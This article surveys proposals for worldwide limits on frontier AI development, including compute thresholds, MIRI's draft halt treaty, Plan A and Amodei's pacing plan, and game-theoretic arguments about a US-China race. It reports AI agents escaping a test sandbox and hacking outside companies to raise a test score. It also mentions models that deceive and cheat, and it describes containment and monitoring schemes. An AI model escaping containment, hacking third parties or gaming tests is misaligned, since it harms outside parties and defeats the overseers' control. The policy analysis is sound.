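# Global limits on AI capabilities: whether and when they could be enacted, and what would make them wise

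## What counts as a global limit on AI capabilities

A global limit on AI capabilities is a binding rule, in force in every country able to exceed it, on how capable AI systems may become or how fast they may improve. No such rule exists as of December 2026. Existing AI laws mostly govern what people do with AI or what developers must disclose, and each applies only within its own jurisdiction. In 2023, petitioners demanded a limit on development itself, and by late 2026 senior people at the leading AI companies were asking for something close to it. Supporters disagree over whether development should stop or only slow down. Opponents think a worldwide limit would fail, or would do more harm than the AI it held back.

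### How developers build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems existing at a given time. Today these are neural networks, or "models", which use very long lists of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output. Training sets the weights by feeding the network an example, measuring how wrong the output is, shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating these steps an enormous number of times. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the result is "grown more than designed", and that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. This complicates a government's attempt to forbid a particular capability, because nobody can be sure before training whether a new model will have it.

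Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less equipment than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model requires 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the work, while running it requires only a few. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training runs are therefore rare and conspicuous, unlike copies of the trained model.

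Compute is the computing power used in training and inference. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, with a capital S, which measures speed in operations per second. A cluster of chips running at 10²⁰ FLOPS would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster works at full speed throughout.

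Better methods also make models more capable. This algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, and Barnett cites estimates of its pace that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, then in two years it would require about 10²⁵ at the low estimate and less than 3 × 10²² at the high one. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, as current "reasoning" models do.

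Regulators have nonetheless usually relied on compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP in a US executive order of October 2023 (no longer in force) and 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Thresholds are practical because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities need a model to test and, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Thresholds also burden few firms, because only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and those only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Training compute also depends on physical chips. A small number of factories make virtually all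 the high-end ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

Compute is only a proxy for capability. The amount used in frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), while the thresholds in law stay fixed unless legislators change them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the possibility that developers will learn to spread a training run over many small sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys threshold rules and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. Even if everyone obeys a ceiling on training compute, capability can still grow because training data and algorithms keep improving, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Scher and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *An International Agreement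 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and the treaty they propose would restrict some AI research as well as chips.

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed basing shared limits on another measure, perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity reflects gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. But a developer can measure it only once training is under way, and it probably misses much of what later stages of training add.

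### The risks behind the proposals

People who want a limit mostly fear losing control of AI. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and about misalignment, which Fortune (2026) describes as the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps without any sign until the system has more autonomy. In a small example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because OpenAI was evaluating the agents and no customer was using them, a rule about how customers may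 use AI would not have applied. This is the simplest reason some people want rules on development.

In misuse, the more familiar danger, a person directs a capable system to break into computers or help engineer a pathogen. Pachocki expects misuse and loss of control to become harder to tell apart, since an agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its operator wanted.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would make both dangers arrive faster. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents had also taken over much of the troubleshooting that staff used to do for one another. But people still set the research priorities, and in most of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that agents completed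 successfully, a person had stepped in at least once. This is a long way from a closed loop, though Pachocki has "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into one.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks loss of control is fanciful, and who will reasonably see a burdensome limit as a waste. People who take the danger seriously can also argue for speed, on the grounds that defenders will need powerful AI of their own against the AI that others build. Pachocki calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

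### Three tests

A capability limit restricts how capable AI systems may become or how fast they may improve, not only how people use them. To count as global, it must cover every country able to exceed it. It must also be binding, so that developers and states face consequences for breaking it and cannot simply change their minds.

A limit can be global without every state signing it, because a country with no prospect of reaching the limit can stay outside without weakening it. But a country outside the agreement may later become able to reach the limit. Finke considers a treaty among the NATO members and China, and imagines a state outside it acquiring enough chips for a training run at the agreed ceiling. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a limit that is global when signed could stop being global by the following year.

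Most of the measures that people call limits on AI fail at least one test:

- **A voluntary company pledge** is not binding. When six American companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and no court enforces that kind of bond.
- **A national licensing law**, under which a developer needs the state's permission for a large training run, binds and restricts development but fails on coverage, because a developer abroad needs no licence. Matching laws in every capable country would pass.
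- **Chip export controls aimed at one rival** also fail on coverage. They may slow the rival, but they leave the exporting country free to build whatever it likes.
- **A duty to report training above a compute threshold** concerns development without restricting it. The developer files the report and carries on.
- **A company's own temporary stop in training** is not binding, since the company can resume when it chooses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own training; rivals were under no obligation to do the same.
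- **A ban on one use**, such as designing biological weapons, could bind every country and would still fail the test on development. Developers could go on training models able to do the forbidden work, and anyone with a copy of the weights could ignore the ban.

These measures may still be worth having. With a reporting duty, for instance, a government learns who is training what, which it would need to know if it wanted to impose a ceiling later.

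### Pause, halt and pacing

Wide public debate about limits began on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to ban all AI research or affect systems already on the market. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the leading labs did not stop.

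The signatories asked for a pause, which is a stop at a chosen capability level for a planned period. More recent versions are longer and start later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) opens with a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI has the abilities of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

A halt stops advances in capability with no end date, and the parties lift it only when stated conditions are met. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. Five Nobel laureates signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

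Pacing means continuing development at a deliberately slower rate. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require, which the signatories believe the world lacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did Pachocki. The Decoder observed that the signatories wanted the means to slow development, not a stop or a pause. Barnett argues that slowing AI takes largely the same monitoring equipment and institutions as halting it, so the practical difference may be smaller than it sounds.

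Under any of the three, each party will want to know whether the others comply, and verification is how they check. A breakout is a party's secret advance beyond the agreed limit, and the response window is the time a rival has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. A pause can shorten that window even if every party complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains that compute keeps growing while the frontier stands still, so a secret project that starts from behind catches up sooner. This growth in compute also creates an overhang, which is unused potential, such as stockpiled chips or methods, that allows a rapid jump once the limit ends. If governments wait too long to act, they may pass a point of no return, after which they can no longer impose an adequate limit.

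So far the debate has produced only requests. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States government saw no need for global controls, while China did not oppose oversight within a UN framework. On December 2 Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, was still urging AI companies to agree on limits among themselves as a first step.

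### Feasible, effective and wise

People arguing about limits often confuse whether a limit is feasible, effective or wise. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes these questions in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint". A limit is feasible if governments could agree on it and enforce it. It is effective if it would hold capabilities down and so reduce the danger. It is wise if it would do more good than harm, counting what people lose by waiting.

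Suppose the United States, China and every other capable state freeze frontier AI at its present level. Inspectors can check the data centres, and restrictions on research keep better algorithms from undoing the freeze. The treaty lets the parties resume only once there is a formal proof that more capable AI will be safe. After some years, safety researchers have removed most of the danger, but the proof has not come and perhaps never will. This limit is feasible and effective, but from then on it is unwise, because each further year adds very little safety and delays whatever safe AI could do against disease or other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith thinks an ideally coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years, but he warns against exit conditions this strict. He argues that the decision to continue a pause should depend on the benefits and harms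 of another year's delay.

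## A halt, a timed pause and a slower pace

Proposals for a capability limit differ most over how long it should last and what should end it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, want a halt that could last decades. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, wants the United States and China to slow down together and then pause for about five years. Dario Amodei wants companies like Anthropic to keep training better models, but more slowly. Each proposal is detailed enough for critics to dispute specific parts of it.

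### MIRI's draft agreement

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with what people intend, and that developers are on course to build one before anybody finds out. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry, so the researchers want governments to stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to resume.

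Under the draft, governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and be monitored by officials, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the 2023 US order. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it produces something dangerous, and they think setting the ceiling too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

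Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at full speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

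The most contentious part is a legal prohibition on some research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. First, methods are steadily improving, by their estimate threefold a year. After two years at that rate, governments would have to monitor clusters of about two chips to get the protection a sixteen-chip limit gives today, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. Second, improvement sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, and another such jump might come with little warning. Third, someone might find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's.

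The prohibition would cover research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that mid-sized training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

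People could still legally use existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but the larger groups of chips that run existing models would be monitored. The authors also list drawbacks. The world would forgo useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and states would gain powers that they could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse on this last point, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

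The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. The authors think neither country can do much alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them kept trying to build superintelligence, coalition members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project.

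Scher and colleagues admit that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement". They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as concern grows, which is how arms control has usually developed. They leave the conditions for ending the halt partly open. Governments might wait until alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and until experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. These conditions are less demanding than the formal proof that Carlsmith warned against requiring, but if experts must agree, a large enough group of doubters could still prolong the halt.

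Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing to the AI Futures Project, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a halt of this length may not survive. He is defending the project's shorter timetable, and he points to the record of arms control. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades but lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after fifty years and nobody had used the time, the race would begin again. Meanwhile, chips and methods would improve until a university laboratory could train a dangerous model, and then no government could be sure that others were complying. Like Carlsmith, Alexander also takes into account the dangers that AI might help prevent, including nuclear war.

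The research ban partly answers this, because it is meant to stop methods from improving. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement may not last as long as necessary. They expect that leaders may one day have to choose between letting a rival's secret project get ahead and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. They would still plan for a long halt, because leaders can end it early if it proves longer than needed, while a five-year halt might end before the work is done.

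The draft has also become dated. It restricts training but leaves inference mostly unrestricted, which works only if no existing model is dangerous to run. The draft says that models able to automate much of AI research would also call for more invasive controls on inference. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build the next generation. If that is right, a treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls from the start.

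### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a year-by-year scenario of what they call Plan A, which they recommend rather than predict. The AI Futures Project explained at the launch that, in this timeline, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Instead, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI capabilities at top-expert level in 2035 and go on to superintelligence in 2040.

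The United States and China do not trust each other, so the authors looked for a deal that would be safe to sign even with a partner determined to cheat. As Alexander describes it, the two governments would first take control of the supply of new chips by ordering the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and other evidence, and declare to each other where the chips are. Finally, they would move the chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect what the other is doing. The authors think the tracing could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that equipment for monitoring the sites would take a year or two to develop.

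Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models inside the licensed sites and could sell access to them. Their governments would cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap at the same time and rate in both countries. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the proceeds, but would have little say in decisions.

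The AI Futures Project proposes making all AI research public, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach. One purpose is to help governments understand what companies are doing, since they can't enforce safety rules otherwise. The other is to let dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single firm or person controls the only superintelligence. The project regards such control as almost as bad as losing control to the AI itself.

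The pause comes at top-expert level because the authors think people could still contain AI of that ability even if it were misaligned. In Alexander's account, the systems run inside guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do and refer anything suspicious to human monitors, while teams of people and AI test the defences. None of this would hold a superintelligence, so the plan is to have the contained systems work on alignment before anyone builds one. They would also do much of the world's other work, and the scenario has economies growing by more than 100 per cent a year during this period. The authors offer this growth as an answer to people who fear that a pause means stagnation, but it is probably the most speculative element of the scenario.

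The pause would end once there is confidence that the systems are aligned, which the authors guess could happen around 2040. Governments would then give aligned AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected or appointed leaders would go on making policy. Alexander treats the date as a convenience of the story, and thinks people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advise it. There is less room for delay before the handover, because the authors estimate that someone using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors never found might reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.

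Plan A's weakness is that if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. By 2035 the world would have far more chips than in 2029. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares these extra chips to dry wood that a spark could set alight. Publication would add to the danger, because everyone would know the methods that governments had forbidden and a defector could use them almost at once. More companies and countries would also be able to try.

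How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Forethought, a research group, argues that if extinction is already 99 per cent likely, a race a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have kept AI from improving itself explosively, it says a failed Plan A removes that shortage and may raise the risk a great deal.

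The AI Futures Project anticipated the problem and proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", a name adapted from the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The new data centres would be deliberately built to be vulnerable, so that if the agreement failed, each side could destroy the other's before anyone used them to race ahead. This should also discourage a government from breaking the agreement, since it would expect to lose its own chips. The plan works only if each side believes the other would carry out the threat. Published methods would also remain known, although they are worth less without chips to run them on.

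A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that controlling data centres will not be enough while researchers can freely share ideas, because somebody will probably publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to limit advanced work to people with security clearances and make leaks a crime. An author replied that the plan already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. The author was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the harm.

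Another participant saw a problem with secrecy itself. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and one laboratory discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would have it, and each could run it without the other knowing. The commenter defending the restrictions accepted that this would be very bad news, but argued that the restrictions would delay the discovery. The dispute is over whether secrecy would slow researchers enough to justify hiding their work from outsiders.

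### Amodei's pacing plan

In the first of two essays on pacing, published in September 2026, Amodei argues that pausing in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers have something to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

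Faster progress since the summer prompted the essay, as did the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in harm.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, from organisations such as the AI evaluator METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
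2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the third step could produce a global limit, and it is the one with the least detail. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, it becomes a recommendation that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Most of the second essay is about American law. It sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

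1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic has offered voluntarily becomes compulsory for all frontier companies.
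4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it must wait before using that model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Above set levels of capability, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The fourth principle is the newest. AI companies have used their own models for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently, and Amodei doesn't object to that. He sees the danger in models building their successors without anyone understanding what is happening. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period before a new model can be used to improve AI. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could extend it. During that time, researchers could study the new model while people and older models continued improving AI.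 Federal law would set a minimum, and American states could go further.

Anthropic has begun to apply parts of this to itself. It has let in embedded evaluators and will wait 14 days before it uses a model that advances the frontier to research ways of making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

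Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment and security, and is now moving more than a hundred others. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September to letting the industry police itself.

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that safe AI is possible. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Amodei only briefly discusses why a verified pause that included China would be infeasible. The worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that China did not join.

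Critics of the plan mostly say that it would gain too little time. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimated the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The
 main estimate assumed that a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the median result, full automation of AI research came about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay in pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects that this last figure is slightly too low, and the estimates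 for the longer wait are very uncertain, but all of the estimated delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. In September, Amodei seemed to be offering to slow to 50 km/h, but after the November essay Häggström revised that figure to 85. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

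Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, so the fairer comparison is with the proposed law. He says of the postponed training run that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of its lead in six weeks. The delay is therefore a real sacrifice for the company, but its rivals can still move ahead, so the world as a whole may gain hardly any time.

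The fifth principle could in theory impose a much longer delay, because a model could not proceed until its safety caught up. But someone would have to decide when that had happened, and Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A with Lifland, prefer a rule that relies less on such judgements. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they propose making companies use less of their compute to improve capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and just over half of all compute goes to serving customers. The company keeps its chips and its income while its research slows. Officials would still have to decide which projects count as capability research, but not whether a given model is safe.

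### How the three designs differ

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A | The pacing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Progress beyond a shared ceiling, which rises until AI reaches top-expert level | Nothing outright; new models wait before helping to build others, and models with inadequate safety cannot proceed |
| **For how long** | Possibly decades | About five years, from 2035 to 2040, after a managed slowdown from 2029 | No set period; 60 to 90 days per model at first |
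| **Who must join** | The United States and China, then all other countries | The United States and China; others join with little say | Frontier companies, then democracies, then authoritarian states if possible |
| **What the parties check** | Where chips are, how owners use them, and what researchers work on | Where chips are and what happens in the licensed data centres | Companies' safety practices and their use of new models |
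| **What ends it** | A record of success in alignment, expert consensus, and controls on misuse | Confidence that the AI systems are aligned | No end date; each model proceeds once it meets the rules |

These differences stem from a disagreement about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would make a large difference. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and Scher and colleagues want to be ready for decades. The time needed largely determines whether China has to take part. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A longer slowdown would use up that lead, so even the year or two that Amodei wants would probably require either an agreement with China or some way of slowing China down. Amodei relies partly on slowing China down, and Mowshowitz (2026),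 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the November essay backs three bills aimed at restraining China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has room for reasonable precautions, but complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks very small.

The designs also require different inspections. A waiting period inside a company may not be much easier to check than a worldwide halt, because the company could break it by running the forbidden research on chips that the evaluators never see. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, concludes that nearly every form of pacing requires companies to disclose how they use their compute and auditors to confirm it. Plan A and MIRI's draft both depend on similar information, gathered on a much larger scale.

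Someone who favours one design can therefore support early steps towards another. Lifland backs Amodei's first three principles and likes the waiting period, but would prefer the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious. It would then try to negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. If China seemed determined to race whatever the offer, the United States would resume development, going as slowly as it could without falling behind. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, has not settled the choice between the two treaties. In the discussion under the launch post, one of its replies called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

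## Whether rival states would agree and keep their word

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both require the United States and China to hold back at the same time, and many people think rivals never would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hoping for a safety treaty "seems fanciful". Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, wrote this year, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and argues against both.

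### The argument from competition

The case against a global limit runs roughly like this:

1. No authority stands above states, so a country will join a limit, and stay in it, only if that serves its own interests.
2. Whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive economic and military advantage.
3. Racing is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does. If the rival stops, racing wins the prize. If the rival races, stopping means defeat.
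4. A treaty cannot change this, because one side could build in secret and the other would find out too late.
5. So both countries race, even if each would prefer that neither did.

Aschenbrenner adds that fear of AI won't help much, because a government that takes the technology seriously enough to fear it will also see that dominance is at stake, and will be more tempted to build it. Ash's main point is that the threat of retaliation wouldn't restrain countries as it does with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and each side holds fire because the other could fire back. But if safety advocates are right about superintelligence, building it is already using it, and a country that held back would have no way to retaliate.

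Events seem to support this. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition the following month, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Alibaba's plan to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

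Most people accept that states look after themselves, but some dispute the premise that racing is a state's best choice *whatever its rival does*. If that premise is true, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent. Mutual betrayal is therefore the only stable outcome, even though it leaves both worse off than if both had stayed silent.

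A stag hunt has different incentives. Two hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other does, because half a stag is worth more than a rabbit, and hunt rabbits if the other does, because going after the stag alone yields nothing. Neither hunter gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. To cooperate, the hunters don't need anyone to punish defection, but each must be confident that the other will go after the stag.

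### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith argues that an AI race can easily be a stag hunt. In one example, a government believes that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and otherwise it will shape the world that follows. If its rival builds it first, the government thinks the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival will shape that world. If both hold back, it expects the eventual risk to be 10 per cent and the resulting world order to be somewhere between what the two sides want.

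Suppose this government values extinction at 0, a world it controls at 1, and a shared world at *m*. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*m*. The government should then hold back if it values a shared world at more than about 56 per cent (0.5/0.9) of a world it controls, even without a treaty or a threat, because racing would put its own population in too much danger.

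If the rival races, the answer changes. Suppose the government values a world under its rival at 0.2, and a shared order at 0.6, which is halfway between that and its own. Suppose also that each side has an even chance of winning a race. The government's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| **Government races** | 0.50 | 0.29 |

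The government does best by doing whatever its rival does, so this is a stag hunt. Holding back gains only 0.04 if the rival also holds back and loses 0.21 if the rival races, so the government should hold back only if it is at least 84 per cent sure that the rival will too. If it valued the rival's world more highly, at 0.6, and the shared order at 0.8, then 37 per cent would be enough.

A more hostile government is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it sees no value in a world under its rival, the halfway point drops to 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth only 0.45. Racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.5, so the government races whatever the rival does. Yet it would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which is worth 0.25. The sceptics' premise is therefore right for some governments and wrong for others, even when those governments agree exactly on the danger. This also gives Aschenbrenner's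 point some force, because the more power a government expects superintelligence to confer, the less it may value a shared order compared with one of its own.

### When beliefs differ

The estimate of danger matters just as much. If the government thought that building first carried a 20 per cent risk instead of 50, racing against a restrained rival would be worth 0.8, and *m* would have to exceed 0.89 before restraint was better. The threshold also depends on how much restraint reduces the risk. If holding back only reduced the risk from 50 to 40 per cent, *m* would have to exceed 0.83.

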